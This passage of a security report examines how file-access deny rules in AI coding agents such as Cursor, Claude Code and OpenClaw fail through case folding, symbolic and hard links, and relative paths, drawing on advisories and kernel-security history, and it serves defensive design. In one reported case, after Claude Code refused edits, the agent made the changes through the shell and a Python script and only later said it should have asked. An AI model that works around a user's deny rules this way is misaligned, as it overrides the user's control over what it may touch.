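The fixes differed in what they normalised. According to Lakera, version 1.7 of the editor normalised paths and compared them case-insensitively. The GCVE entry for the command-line agent identifies the code change but doesn't describe what it does. Cursor's third advisory, *Sensitive File Modification*, attributes the flaw to short names and data streams, and the fix normalised paths for NTFS before applying the protections. GCVE's *Cursor's Sensitive File Modification can Lead to NTFS Path Quirks* (2025) confirms that only systems supporting NTFS were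 affected.

Lakera concluded that protections should consider what the agent intends, not just the syntax of a file name. This has some merit, since an agent can make a harmful edit even to a correctly identified file. But a check on intentions would still have to detect that the agent was about to change mcp.json. The immediate mistake was in how Cursor matched file names, and Cursor fixed it with ordinary code. Case folding was unrelated to separate flaws in Cursor's ignore file (CVE-2025-64110) and its handling of symbolic links (CVE-2026-50549).

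### Whether ignoring case is enough

Cursor 1.7 matched file names regardless of case, but later versions in the same series still missed short names and data streams. Git's developers had dealt with letter case and short names together almost eleven years earlier, so at least the short-name problem was already public knowledge. Christey's 2006 account of denylists that need one patch per variant fits Cursor rather well, although two rounds of fixes are few to judge by.

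A file that does not exist yet is harder to protect. Suppose Ana's project has no .env, her Mac's disk ignores case, and she has told the agent not to create .env. The agent could create .ENV, which the shop's code would later open as .env. Canonicalization can't turn .ENV into .env because, until the file exists, the system has no stored spelling to return and no inode to compare. The harness can resolve the directory that will contain the file, but it must itself fold the case of the filename.

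A denylist check may also fold a file name differently from the disk. Basu and colleagues point out that an ordinary program cannot determine which folding rules will apply to a file. They considered a tool that would check an archive for colliding names before anyone unpacked it. The tool might use different folding rules from the destination, and it would miss collisions with files already there. Even if it checked the destination, another program could change the directory before the copying began.

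One proposal is to have the operating system compare the names instead, when it opens the file. A program could then ask to overwrite a file only if the stored name matched exactly, and get an error if the names matched only because of case folding. Linux has no such option, and the kernel layer that would need to provide it cannot currently tell what kind of matching the disk's file system uses. A later dissertation, *Your Name is My Name*, broadened the tests by automatically generating variations of case and encoding, which should help developers find missed spellings but cannot prove that none remain.

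A harness that can't tell whether a disk is case-sensitive could ignore case everywhere, as Git does for .git. On a case-sensitive disk, it would then block some files the user didn't mean to forbid. The 12,237 colliding names in Debian overstate this problem for a denylist, because a deny rule affects only names that resemble one of its entries. Few projects have a harmless file called .ENV, but a rule against a common word such as "secrets" is more likely to block an unrelated Secrets directory. Applying Windows rules everywhere would also cause errors, since Linux allows colons in ordinary file names and a harness that treated everything after a colon as a stream label would misread them.

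Ignoring case makes an allowlist permit more. If Ana permits docs on a Linux disk, a harness that ignores case will also permit Docs, which may be a different directory that she never approved. Exact comparison is safer. On her Mac, it might refuse a request for Docs even though the disk would open the permitted directory, but Ana would see the refusal and could correct it. If the disk's case sensitivity is unknown, a harness should ignore case when applying deny rules and respect it when applying allow rules.

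## Claude Code's deny rules and symbolic links, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025 and again in January 2026, Anthropic fixed how Claude Code's deny rules handle symbolic links. Before each fix, the agent could open a file through a symlink with another name, even if the user had written a correct deny rule for that file.

### Two advisories

The first flaw, CVE-2025-59829, affected Claude Code versions before 1.0.120. According to the flaw's entry in the CVE register, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2025), those versions "failed to account for symlinks when checking permission deny rules". If a user had denied Claude Code access to a file, but it had access to a symlink pointing to that file, it could still access the file. In Ana's project, the rule against .env would have blocked a request for .env but not one for config.txt, which is a symlink to .env.

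The second flaw, CVE-2026-25724, affected versions before 2.1.7. According to MITRE's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026), Claude Code "failed to strictly enforce deny rules" when it opened files through symbolic links. This entry describes only reading the forbidden file, with /etc/passwd as an example, while the first describes access in general.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) credits the first flaw to vinai, a user of HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The second was found by a researcher at Terra Security, a company that tests other companies' defences. Terra Security's *When AI Becomes the Attack Surface* describes how the researcher noticed that several security-testing tools were essentially wrappers around Claude Code, wondered what would happen if someone ran them on a malicious repository, and then tested the deny rules that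 Anthropic's documentation offered for sensitive files. The company's *The Industry Is Fixated on AI Finding Vulnerabilities* dates the disclosure to January 1, 2026, and Anthropic released the fix thirteen days later.

The deny rule failed because Claude Code's harness mishandled symlinks, an ordinary programming error that Anthropic corrected in the program. Terra presents the flaw as an attack on meaning rather than on code, because text in a repository can persuade an agent to open a particular file. An attacker could steer the agent this way, and a check on file names can't prevent that. But a deny rule is meant to block access when the agent does try to open the wrong file.

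### What a score of 2.3 measures

Both flaws are rated low severity, at 2.3 out of 10. That seems odd, because they could let the agent open a file the user had told it not to open.

The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns answers to a fixed set of questions about a flaw into a number. NVD's *CVE-2025-59829 Detail* (2025) and *CVE-2026-25724 Detail* (2026) attribute the 2.3 to GitHub, which issued both CVE numbers and used CVSS version 4.0. NVD has not scored either flaw under that version. Both flaws score much higher under version 3.1. For the first, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists both 2.3 and 6.5, and Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) names NVD as the source of the 6.5. For the second, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) lists 7.5.

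| | CVE-2025-59829 | CVE-2026-25724 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix released | September 19, 2025 (1.0.120) | January 14, 2026 (2.1.7) |
| Advisory published | October 3, 2025 | February 6, 2026 |
| CVSS 4.0 score | 2.3, low | 2.3, low |
| Loss of confidentiality, 4.0 | Low | Low |
| CVSS 3.1 score | 6.5, medium | 7.5, high |
| Loss of confidentiality, 3.1 | High | High |
| Action by the user, 3.1 | Required | Not required |

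The two 3.1 scores differ only because of the last row, and it is hard to see why the answers there should differ, since both flaws need somebody to run the agent where it can reach a suitable link. The confidentiality rating matters more, because a rating of "low" would have given 3.1 scores of 4.3 and 5.3.

GitHub also rates both flaws as causing a low loss of integrity, meaning that an attacker could alter something, and the second as causing a low loss of availability. Neither rating fits the second advisory well, because reading a file doesn't change it or make it unavailable. The 3.1 ratings fit the description better because they include only a high loss of confidentiality.

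A low score is defensible. GitHub noted that an attack requires certain conditions, presumably a deny rule and a link to the file it names. When the agent reads a file, the contents go into its conversation with the model, and an attacker still needs a way to get them out. At worst, the flaw leaves the user as exposed as someone who never wrote a deny rule. CISA found no exploitation of either flaw on the day it was published, judged that an attack would not be easy to automate, and rated the technical impact as partial.

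But the CVSS confidentiality rating doesn't account for whether the user had forbidden access to the file. A "low" rating means the disclosure causes no direct, serious loss. That fits /etc/passwd, which any program can read and which on modern systems lists accounts but not their passwords, but it doesn't fit a private key or Ana's .env, the kinds of files people mainly write deny rules for. A user may also have relied on the rule when taking risks, such as letting the agent work through a stranger's code unattended. Terra conceded that the flaw "may not seem particularly severe" on its own, but argued that it becomes serious when the repository is hostile. For anyone whose deny list contains keys or passwords, the higher scores are the better guide.

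### What is not public about the fixes

Users whose copies of Claude Code updated automatically got the first fix two weeks before its advisory came out, and the second just over three weeks before. Users who updated by hand could not have learned about the fixes from Anthropic's release notes for versions 1.0.120 and 2.1.7, because neither set mentions symbolic links. The notes for 1.0.120 list five changes, including one security fix, which concerns permission checks on shell commands. The notes for 2.1.7 also include a security fix for shell commands.

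The changed code is not public either. For its analysis *CVE-2025-59829*, the security company Miggo searched Claude Code's public repository for the first fix to identify the faulty function. It found no tag for version 1.0.120 or any other 1.x version.

So outsiders can't tell why Anthropic needed a second fix. The first may have covered only some of the ways Claude Code opens files, or a later change may have undone it, as happened to Microsoft's IIS patch in November 2000. The word "strictly" in the second advisory suggests that Claude Code was by then enforcing the rules in some cases but not others. GitLab lists all versions before 2.1.7 as affected, which would include those with the first fix. This suggests that the first fix was incomplete, but only weakly, because databases often fill in such ranges by default. OSV's *GHSA-66m2-gx93-v996* (2025), for instance, lists all earlier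 versions as affected by the first flaw but gives the version that introduced it as unknown.

### Two paths for every rule

By late October 2026, Anthropic had documented that when an agent requests a path that goes through a symlink, Claude Code checks both that path and the path of the file it resolves to against its file rules. This applies to symlinks on macOS, Linux and Windows, and to junctions, a Windows form of directory link.

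Call the requested path r and the resolved path t, and let M(x) mean that the rule's pattern matches path x. Then:

```
a deny rule applies if     M(r) OR  M(t)
an allow rule applies if   M(r) AND M(t)
```

There are four possible combinations. The examples in the last column use Ana's deny rule for .env.

| M(r) | M(t) | Deny rule | Allow rule | Example for the deny rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Applies | Applies | .env, an ordinary file |
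| True | False | Applies | Does not apply | .env, if it is a link to a settings file elsewhere |
| False | True | Applies | Does not apply | config.txt, a link to .env |
| False | False | Does not apply | Does not apply | README.txt, an unrelated file |

Both advisories describe the case in the third row. The agent requests a path that matches no deny rule, but the path resolves through a symbolic link to a file the user has denied.

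The second row shows why checking only the resolved path is not enough. Suppose Ana's team keeps its passwords in one shared file outside the project, and .env is a link to it. Ana has a deny rule for .env, so she would expect a request for .env to fail even though the linked file has a different name. A harness that checked only the resolved path would allow the request.

In the middle rows, where only one path matches, an allow rule does not apply, unlike a deny rule. If Ana has permitted docs, a link inside docs that leads elsewhere matches only on the requested path, and a link elsewhere that leads into docs matches only on the resolved path, so the rule applies to neither. The harness applies deny rules broadly and allow rules narrowly, which is also the safer way to handle letter case when it is unknown whether the disk is case-sensitive.

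Anthropic's own example combines an allow rule with a deny rule. A user has allowed reads in a project directory and denied them in the directory that holds login keys, and the project contains a symlink to a private key. Claude Code blocks the read because the key's real path fails the allow rule and matches the deny rule. The deny rule makes the refusal firm. An allow rule mainly spares the user a prompt, so when one doesn't apply, Claude Code relies on its other checks, which may simply ask the user.

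### Rules that themselves go through a link

Until version 2.1.268, a deny rule could still miss a file if the rule's path contained a symbolic link. On a Mac, /etc is a link to /private/etc. If a user denied everything under /etc, the rule matched a request for /etc/hosts but not one for /private/etc/hosts. The second path contained no link, so it resolved to /private/etc/hosts again, which did not match the rule.

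Since version 2.1.268, a deny or ask rule written through a linked directory also applies at the directory's real location. In effect, Claude Code now resolves links in the rule's path as well as in the requested path. *Claude Code v2.1.263 to v2.1.266 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) dates version 2.1.266 to September 8, 2026, so the fix came at least seven months after the second advisory. It works only on macOS and Linux, and only for patterns that start from a fixed location, such as the root of the disk or the user's home directory. Users of Windows or older versions can get the same protection by writing a second rule for the real location.

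### Writing, opening and other ways in

The documentation describes several more precautions but mostly omits the version that introduced them. If the path the agent asks to edit or write is itself a symlink, the Edit and Write tools refuse and direct the agent to the link's target. The agent then has to make a new request under the file's real name, which is also the name the user sees if Claude Code asks for approval. According to Forkast, Anthropic added a symlink warning to the edit approval dialog on February 5, 2026, shortly before a dispute over what such prompts should show.

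A write can still pass through a symbolic link if a directory in the file's path is a link, or if a shell command does the writing. In March 2026, in the release after 2.1.68, Anthropic fixed a flaw involving linked directories. In acceptEdits mode, where Claude Code makes edits without asking about each one, new files written through a linked parent directory could end up outside the working directory.

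acceptEdits no longer automatically approves writes to a path that appears to be in the working directory but leads outside it. In auto mode, where a classifier (a model that judges whether an action is safe) normally stands in for the user, Claude Code asks the user about such a write unless an allow rule covers it. The prompt shows where the file would actually go. On October 1, 2026, Anthropic also began requiring a person's approval for shell commands that write through a link supplied by the repository, if the link leads to a sensitive file or out of the project. On October 30, it added a setting that makes the editing tools refuse every path outside the working directories, regardless of mode.

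When a path cannot be resolved, for example because two symlinks point at each other, Claude Code fails closed, and its Read, Edit and Write tools refuse the path.

When Claude Code opens a file, it also confirms that the approved path still resolves to the approved location. This closes the check-to-use gap if the tool examines the file it has already opened. If it confirms the path and then opens the file as a separate step, a much shorter gap remains. Anthropic does not document which method Claude Code uses.

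File contents can also reach the model without a call to the Read tool. A user can mention a file in a prompt or paste the path of an image, a connected editor can share the open file, and Claude Code re-reads files that have changed on disk. Read deny rules cover all of these and compare both the named path and the resolved one. Claude Code began applying this check to pasted images and the listings of mentioned directories only in version 2.1.290. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation is difficult to follow in practice because each new way to show the model a file needs the same check.

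Symlinks can also affect how Claude Code treats the settings files that contain the rules. Claude Code normally trusts a user's local settings file without asking, because the user wrote it. If the directory containing the file is a symlink, Claude Code treats the settings as part of the repository and applies their allow rules only after the user agrees to trust the folder. It applies the deny and ask rules at once, since they can only restrict the agent. In October 2026, Anthropic added a warning for organisations whose centrally managed settings file links to a file outside the proper folder.

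### A name that neither lookup reveals

Two comparisons are enough for symbolic links because a symlink stores the path of its target. If fifty symlinks lead to .env, some of them through other symlinks, the kernel resolves them all to the same final path. If the rule names that path, the comparison with t catches all fifty, and the harness doesn't need a list of the symlinks.

A hard link such as Ana's CHANGELOG.txt has no separate target path for the harness to resolve, so r and t are the same string. M(r) and M(t) are both false, which puts the request in the last row of the table, along with README.txt.

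For the same reason, a hard link inside docs matches an allow rule for docs by both its path and the location it resolves to. The check made when the file is opened doesn't help either, because CHANGELOG.txt still resolves to the location that Claude Code approved.

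## Hard links: AppArmor's path rules and the OpenClaw advisory of 2026

Resolving a path doesn't expose a hard link such as Ana's CHANGELOG.txt, because both of the file's names are already in standard form. Linux developers argued over this problem in 2006 and 2007 while deciding whether the kernel should accept security rules written as paths. In early 2026, the developers of two AI assistants fixed it in settings meant to keep an agent inside its workspace.

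### What a file records about its names

An inode stores the file's owner, its access rights, the location of its contents, and a link count, which is the number of directory entries that point to it. It doesn't store the file's names, as Brindle pointed out in *Security Anti-Pattern* (2006).

Adding a name raises the count by one, and deleting a name lowers it by one. *Misunderstanding UNIX security* (2007) demonstrates this with the Linux password file. Once the file had a second name, a directory listing showed a count of 2, and changing the access rights under one name also changed them under the other.

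To find the other name of CHANGELOG.txt, a checker would have to search every directory on that file system for an entry with the same inode number. That is slow on a developer's disk, the checker may not have permission to read some directories, and another program could add a name during the search. Without the search, a link count of 2 doesn't show whether the other name is .env or a harmless second name that Ana gave her change log.

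Ordinary access rights belong to the inode, so adding hard links to a file doesn't weaken them. But these rights don't protect .env from an agent that runs under Ana's account.

### AppArmor's paths and SELinux's labels

AppArmor and SELinux are Linux kernel security modules that confine individual programs more tightly than ordinary access rights do. With AppArmor, an administrator writes a profile listing the paths a program may read, write or run. SELinux attaches a label to each file's inode, and its rules specify which labels a program may use. Adding a hard link to a file doesn't change what SELinux allows, since both names lead to the same label.

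In April 2006, AppArmor developer Tony Jones proposed adding AppArmor to the Linux kernel. He argued that the worst security is the kind nobody deploys because it was too hard. Stephen Smalley, an SELinux developer, answered that the worst security gives "a false sense of security", and that path rules do this because the protected object may be accessible another way. Brindle (2006) quotes both in a mailing-list reply and refers readers to his longer case against path rules.

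In Brindle's main example, a user's shell can read but not write to /etc/hosts, yet it can write to a hard link to that file in the user's home directory. Writing to the link changes /etc/hosts, so the shell's rights to the file depend on which name it uses.

Brindle also objected that nobody can tell from the policy alone who can reach a file. The policy might list every program that may read the password file, but an auditor would also need to know every other name the file has, and those can change while the system runs. Similarly, a colleague who reviews the deny rules in Ana's settings file can't tell from them whether .env is safe.

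### How AppArmor controls the making of links

AppArmor's developers accepted that a new hard link could defeat a path rule, and made the kernel control who may create one. *Kernel Summit 2006* (2006), a report from a meeting of kernel developers, describes this as a way to address the biggest objection to path rules. It also mentions a stronger option, a marker that would prevent anyone from linking to a given file.

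The current manual for AppArmor sets out the rule. A confined program needs permission to create a link under the new name, and the new name may not carry more permissions than the old one. If P(x) is the set of permissions the profile gives on path x, then:

```
a new name n for an existing file t is allowed only if  P(n) ⊆ P(t)
```

AppArmor leaves the permission to make links out of this comparison, and it requires any rule about running the file to be the same for both names. In a comment on the Launchpad bug report *requested_mask="xwracdkm" denied_mask="xwracdkm" with link rule*, a developer says the purpose is to stop a link from bypassing the controls on its target.

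Suppose Ana confines a program with a profile that lets it read, write and create links in docs. The program asks to give three existing files a second name there:

| Existing file | Permissions on it | Permissions under the new name | AppArmor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| .env | None | Read, write | Refuses |
| README.txt | Read | Read, write | Refuses |
| src/cart.js | Read, write, lock | Read, write | Allows |

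This works because the kernel has both names when a program requests the link. Once the link exists, the kernel would have the same problem as any other checker. The comparison also depends on the profile, since an administrator can write a link rule that omits it.

The check doesn't cover links that already exist or that an unconfined program makes. Andi Kleen, defending AppArmor in April 2006, said that it ignored unconfined programs by design. Cox (2006) replied on the mailing list, "All the problems about names remain because of links anyway."

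A reader commenting on *Novell releases AppArmor* (2006) noted that SELinux's strict policy stopped most programs from making hard links to files in /etc. Under SELinux, labels prevent a new name from changing the rules for a file, but an administrator may still not want stray names for system files.

### Permission without prohibition

Crispin Cowan, who worked on AppArmor at Novell, gave a second answer. In the comments on the Kernel Summit report, he agreed that several names for one file "would be a problem in a black-list system", but AppArmor's profiles listed what a program could access. If a profile grants access to a file, another name for that file does no harm. Anyone who has placed an alias for a secret file in a permitted directory must already have had the rights to create that alias.

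Cowan put it more bluntly two years later, in an argument about TOMOYO, another path-based module. Matthew Wilcox had said that, as a system administrator, he would call it a flaw if someone could edit a file he had marked uneditable just by making a hard link to it. Cowan (2008) replied that path-based deny rules are "trivially bypassable, that's why there aren't any" in AppArmor.

Even a defender of path rules made this point, and it applies directly to the deny rules in a coding agent's settings. AppArmor has since moved away from that strict position. Its manual still describes a profile as a whitelist "along with a few other special rules", but the rule language now has a deny qualifier. An AppArmor deny rule still protects a file better than Ana's rule does, because the kernel also stops a confined program from giving the denied file a new name that the profile grants more access to.

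Cowan's argument assumes that something other than the confined program creates the alias in a permitted directory, or that the kernel has checked the link. Neither is true of a typical coding agent. The harness applies its rules to the agent's file tools, but the commands the agent runs have all of Ana's rights, including the right to make links.

### The case for names

The *AppArmor FAQ* (2007), which John Johansen posted to the kernel mailing list, argued that the choice between labels and path rules depends on what an administrator wants to protect. Labels suit secrecy because they stay with the data as it moves through the system. Path rules protect the name, which matters because programs use names to find the right file. The login program, for example, needs /etc/passwd to contain a valid list of accounts, whichever inode that name points to.

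The FAQ also called paths "the natural notation for users to understand what file access rights are being granted". A path rule can cover files that do not exist yet, and changing it doesn't require relabelling the disk. But the kernel has to match strings whenever a program opens a file, which slowed programs by a single-digit percentage.

Labels are ambiguous too because, as Cowan pointed out, several files can share one label. An administrator who wants to grant access to only some of those files must create new labels and then revise every rule that used the old one.

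James Morris objected that labels protect integrity as well as secrecy. Another poster quoted him in a 2007 reply on the Linux kernel mailing list and agreed, but added that SELinux itself uses paths to fix the labels of certain system files that programs create with the wrong label. He gave as a counterexample an IBM mainframe system that keeps both a label and a standard path for every file in one database, but he didn't know how to do the same on Linux, with its mounts and symbolic links.

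In another message to the list, Moffett (2007) drew the distinction most useful to Ana. A rule should be attached to a file's name, as AppArmor does, if the aim is to protect the name, but not if the aim is to protect the data. Ana wants the agent never to see her database password, whatever the file is called, so a path is the wrong thing to attach her rule to by both Moffett's test and the FAQ's. A rule that stops an agent from changing .cursor/mcp.json is closer to AppArmor's case, because Cursor will load whatever file has that name.

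By June 2007, the kernel maintainer Andrew Morton was asking whether the two sides had "irreconcilable differences" (quoted in Machek, 2007). Linus Torvalds had taken the view in 2006 that a module's use of paths was no reason to block it, and he later ruled that path-based modules were acceptable in the kernel. Corbet (2008) reported the ruling in *TOMOYO Linux and pathname-based security* and described such modules as apparently "secure enough" for a number of uses. The ruling let administrators choose either approach, but it didn't refute the hard-link objection.

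### OpenClaw and ZeptoClaw

OpenClaw and ZeptoClaw are personal AI assistants that can read and write files on the user's computer. In March 2026, both projects published advisories about hard links in the workspace to files outside it.

OpenClaw's optional workspaceOnly setting, introduced in *fix(security): add optional workspace-only path guards for fs tools*, limits the agent's file tools to the workspace. It is off by default. Even with the setting on, OpenClaw accepted hard links inside the workspace to files outside it. The agent could read or change the outside files through these links, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25512 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026), which reproduces the advisory. A user called tdjackey reported the flaw.

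ZeptoClaw's advisory, *GHSA-2M67-CXXQ-C3H8* (GCVE, 2026), covers three flaws in its workspace check: a hard-link flaw, a symbolic link whose target did not exist at the time of the check, and a gap between check and use. The project rated the hard-link flaw as medium severity, with a low to medium likelihood, and the other two as high severity.

| | OpenClaw | ZeptoClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | GHSA-3jx4-q2m7-r496 | CVE-2026-32232 |
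| Published | March 4, 2026 | March 12, 2026 |
| Affected versions | Up to 2026.2.24 | Up to 0.7.5 |
| Fixed version | 2026.2.25 | 0.7.6 |
| CVSS 4.0 score | 7.6, high | 8.8, high |
| What the score covers | The hard-link flaw | All three flaws |

The scores therefore don't show that ZeptoClaw's hard-link flaw was worse than OpenClaw's. They also differ partly because the OpenClaw score assumes that the attacker already has some access and that certain conditions hold, while the ZeptoClaw score assumes neither. GitLab's *GHSA-3jx4-q2m7-r496* (2026) gives OpenClaw's flaw 8.1 under the older version 3.1.

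The OpenClaw and ZeptoClaw flaws both score far above the 2.3 that GitHub gave Claude Code's symlink flaws, although all of them let an agent reach a file that the user had tried to block. The higher scores are based on a high loss of confidentiality and integrity, while GitHub's score is based on a low one. Like Claude Code's flaws, OpenClaw's affected only people who had turned the protection on.

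Both restrictions were allowlists, the design that Saltzer and Schroeder, Howard and LeBlanc, and Cowan all preferred. They failed because the hard link was inside the workspace, so a correct check of its path still allowed access to a file that should have been blocked.

The allowlist still exposed less than a denylist would have. A hard link gets around a workspace restriction only if the link is inside the workspace, but it can get around a deny rule from any unlisted path the agent can read. Git doesn't record hard links, so cloning a project can't introduce one, and a program on the user's own computer has to create it. This probably explains ZeptoClaw's modest estimate of the likelihood, but it is less reassuring when the agent can run programs.

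Such flaws are hard to count. MITRE's catalogue has a separate entry for hard links, CWE-62, and GCVE's *CWE-62* lists seven vulnerabilities under it, but two of them are the same ZeptoClaw advisory and another concerns injected Java code. OpenClaw's flaw is filed under the general entry for following links, and Snyk's *Symlink Attack Affecting openclaw package* (2026) calls it a symlink attack. Other hard-link flaws may never reach a database, such as the one a researcher found in his own prototype.

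### Refusing every file with more than one name

OpenClaw fixed the flaw by refusing hard-linked files when it checks the workspace boundary. The new check covers the tools that read, write and edit files, the tool that applies patches, and the path checks for directories shared with a sandbox. The developers added tests for each.

A check of this kind reads the link count from the inode and refuses the file if the count is above 1. It applies only to files, because on many file systems each subdirectory adds to a directory's link count. It should also read the count from the file that the harness has already opened, because the path could otherwise point to a different file between the check and the opening.

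This check is useful because it doesn't require a list of the file's other names. The harness refuses any file with a second name, so it fails closed. The same check would protect Ana's .env under the name CHANGELOG.txt. It would also refuse .env under its own name, which is what she wants.

The drawback is that many hard links are harmless. When a developer clones a Git project from another directory on the same disk, Git normally hard-links the stored history instead of copying it. pnpm, which installs JavaScript packages, keeps one copy of each package on the disk and often hard-links its files into every project that uses it. Casey Schaufler, whose message Moffett was answering, mentioned that the gzip, gunzip and zcat commands on Fedora were all links to one file.

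The check would disrupt an agent's work more in some of these cases than in others. An agent rarely needs to open Git's stored history directly, since it is compressed and Git has commands for reading it. But an agent often reads the source code of installed packages to find out how to call them, and in a pnpm project the check could refuse most of those files.

Unlike a read, an edit to a package file that pnpm has linked also changes the shared copy, which affects every other project that links to it. A harness could reasonably refuse all edits to files with several names and ask the user about reads. But the user would have little information for deciding, because the prompt could show only the name the agent requested and the number of other names.

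OpenClaw also had false alarms. On March 2, 2026, two days before the advisory came out, *fix(plugins): allow hardlinks for bundled plugins* (markfietje and Hoffman, 2026) changed the program to accept hard links in its bundled plugins, after two bug reports. The commit message doesn't identify the check that caused the trouble, so the workspace fix may not have been responsible. The reports still show that real installations contain hard links that nobody planted.

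An exception for bundled plugins is easy to defend because their files come from OpenClaw's own developers, but one for a project's installed packages is harder to defend because the agent can usually write to that directory. Before adopting a rule against hard links, a team can estimate how much it would block by counting the files in its workspace that have more than one link. A project cloned over the network may have none if its package manager doesn't create links.

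### Linux's own restriction on hard links

When the Linux setting protected_hardlinks is on, users can't make hard links to other people's files unless they can already read and write them. Cook and Kerrisk's *proc.5* dates the setting to kernel version 3.6. Ubuntu's *File handling* says Ubuntu had a similar restriction earlier, from version 10.10.

The Linux kernel's *Documentation for /proc/sys/fs/* explains the threat behind this setting. On a computer with several users, one of them could leave a hard link in a shared directory, and a program with full administrator rights might follow it and act on the wrong file. Two of the CWE-62 entries describe similar flaws in Parallels Desktop on the Mac, where an attacker could make a component with administrator rights write to a file of the attacker's choice. The Linux setting also stops users from preserving an old, vulnerable program by giving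 it a second name before the administrator replaces it.

None of this applies when the agent runs as Ana, because she owns .env. *hard link restrictions*, a message to the kernel-hardening mailing list, quotes a comment in the kernel's code saying that a file's owner "can hardlink all they like". The message proposes a stricter mode that would forbid users from linking to anyone else's files, even ones they can read and write. That wouldn't help Ana either, because she and the agent are the same user to the kernel.

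The setting becomes useful if the agent has its own account, with no rights to Ana's private files. The agent then can't make links to them, and ordinary access rights would stop it from opening them under any name. OpenClaw's *Secure file operations* similarly calls the program's current path checks a "library guardrail" rather than a sandbox. For real limits on damage, it relies on file permissions, separate user accounts, containers and the rules on which tools the agent may use.

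## Relative rules and mounted drives: when a rule guards the wrong place

A deny rule can fail without any alias if the harness applies it in the wrong directory. *Claude Code deny rules* (Bell Main, 2026) describes how a single dot made a Claude Code rule protect the wrong repository. Mounted drives cause a related problem when one remote folder appears at several places in the file tree and a rule covers only one of them.

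### One dot and two repositories

Bell Main was building a course on secure software development in two repositories, one for the program code and one for the teaching material. The teaching material deliberately included fake passwords and insecure code for learners to find. Each repository had a directory called content. The code repository's settings contained this deny rule, which Bell Main had intended for that repository's own content directory:

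```
Edit(./content/**)
```

In Claude Code, a path that begins with "./" is relative to the current directory, not to the repository that holds the settings file. The session started in the code repository but did most of its work in the other repository, so the rule applied there instead. It blocked edits to the teaching material, which the agent was supposed to change, and stopped protecting the directory Bell Main meant it to protect.

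The mistake was discovered only because the rule blocked the agent's edits. When Claude Code first refused an edit, the agent reported the refusal and made the change through the shell instead. After more refusals, it wrote that it had worked around the rule more than once and "should have asked first". Bell Main initially assumed that a content-safety rule was blocking the insecure examples, and told the agent to loosen it. The agent then traced the refusals to the code repository's settings.

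A second rule, against reading the code repository's .env file, failed without any such sign. It also began with "./", so it stopped covering that file when the session moved. Nobody noticed until Bell Main had another AI agent review the proposed fix. The first rule might also have kept failing silently if the second repository had not happened to contain a content directory.

The reviewer also found gaps in Bell Main's hooks, programs that Claude Code runs before a tool call and that can block it. The hooks did not handle relative paths, symlinked paths or paths containing "..", and they let the call through if a helper program was missing. By default, Claude Code also lets the call through when a hook fails. In October 2026, Anthropic added a setting that makes a failed hook block the call instead.

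Replacing "./content" with "/content" would tie the rule to the session's main directory instead of the current one. Bell Main delayed this fix to write a test first, because the main directory depends on where the session starts. To pass, Claude Code must refuse both an edit and a shell write to the protected directory in a fresh session, whether the current directory is the top of the repository, a subdirectory or the other repository. In the meantime, Bell Main kept sessions in the code repository and had the agent reach the other one by absolute path, but the agent once changed directory in the middle of a task.

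The test should include the shell write because the agent's workaround used Python, and Claude Code's deny rules don't cover scripts that open files themselves. A correctly anchored rule would have blocked the edit tool but not the script.

### Where a pattern starts

This is one user's account, but Anthropic's documentation confirms the behaviour behind it. A file rule in Claude Code can start from four different places. Ana could try to protect the secrets directory in her web shop in any of these ways:

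```
//home/ana/shop/secrets/**   from the root of the disk
~/shop/secrets/**            from Ana's home directory
/secrets/**                  from a directory set by the settings file
secrets/**                   from the current directory
```

The third form is easy to misread because a single leading slash normally means the root of the disk. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* described this form as relative to the project root. Anthropic now says that the starting point, or anchor, depends on which settings file contains the rule.

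Ana has three such files. Her team shares the project settings through the repository, the local settings hold her own choices for that repository, and the user settings apply to all her projects. Suppose she adds a deny rule for /secrets/** to one of them. The table shows which directory the rule protects on Mac or Linux, depending on where she starts the session.

| File containing the rule | Session starts in /home/ana/shop | Session starts in /home/ana/shop/api |
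|---|---|---|
| Project settings | /home/ana/shop/secrets | None, because Claude Code does not load the file |
| Local settings | /home/ana/shop/secrets | /home/ana/shop/api/secrets |
| User settings | /home/ana/.claude/secrets | /home/ana/.claude/secrets |

The project settings don't apply in the second column because, as Anthropic notes, Claude Code looks for them only in the current directory's own .claude folder. Since version 2.1.211, Claude Code has kept the local settings file at the top of the repository, even for sessions that start further down, but Anthropic says it still resolves the file's rules from the session's main directory. Ana would be editing a file in /home/ana/shop, but its rule would protect a directory in /home/ana/shop/api that may not exist.

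The rule in the user settings never protects the project. For user rules that should apply inside projects, Anthropic recommends an absolute path or one that starts from the home directory. If Ana shares a rule with either kind of path, it may not work for colleagues who keep the project somewhere else.

Ana's original rule, which denies reading .env, blocks any .env file in the current directory or below it, but not one in a parent directory or another project. If her session moves into api, the rule no longer covers /home/ana/shop/.env, the file she wrote it for. The rule //\*\*/.env, from Anthropic's May documentation, blocks every .env file on the disk wherever the session is. This is the better rule because files with that name nearly always hold secrets. It still misses the hard link CHANGELOG.txt, which has a different name.

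A user can also move a session deliberately with the /cd command. As of version 2.1.246, Claude Code applies the new directory's project settings, including its permission rules, immediately after the move. In earlier versions, those settings took effect only when the user resumed the session. Hooks that the move activates still receive the original project's root as their project directory, so a hook and a deny rule from the same settings file can apply to different projects.

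In Docker's own agent, by contrast, relative entries in the allow and deny lists start from the directory where the session began, or from one the user specifies at launch, according to Docker's *Filesystem Tool*. The agent's relative requests start there too. With this approach, Bell Main's rule would have stayed with the code repository. But if a session had begun in the wrong directory, the rule would still have applied in the wrong place, and Bell Main tested the fix because of that same doubt.

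A developer who wants the agent to leave .env alone in whichever project it is working on benefits from a rule that follows the session, while a rule about one particular directory should stay tied to that directory. The two kinds of rule are easy to confuse in Claude Code because they look so similar.

### How deep a pattern reaches

The same relative pattern can also cover more directories as a deny rule than as an allow rule. Suppose Ana's session is at the top of her project, which has one docs directory there and another in vendor/payments, where she keeps a supplier's code.

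| Pattern | As an allow rule | As a deny or ask rule |
|---|---|---|
| docs/\*\* | Top-level docs only | Both |
| /docs/\*\*, in the project settings | Top-level docs only | Top-level docs only |
| \*\*/docs/\*\* | Both | Both |

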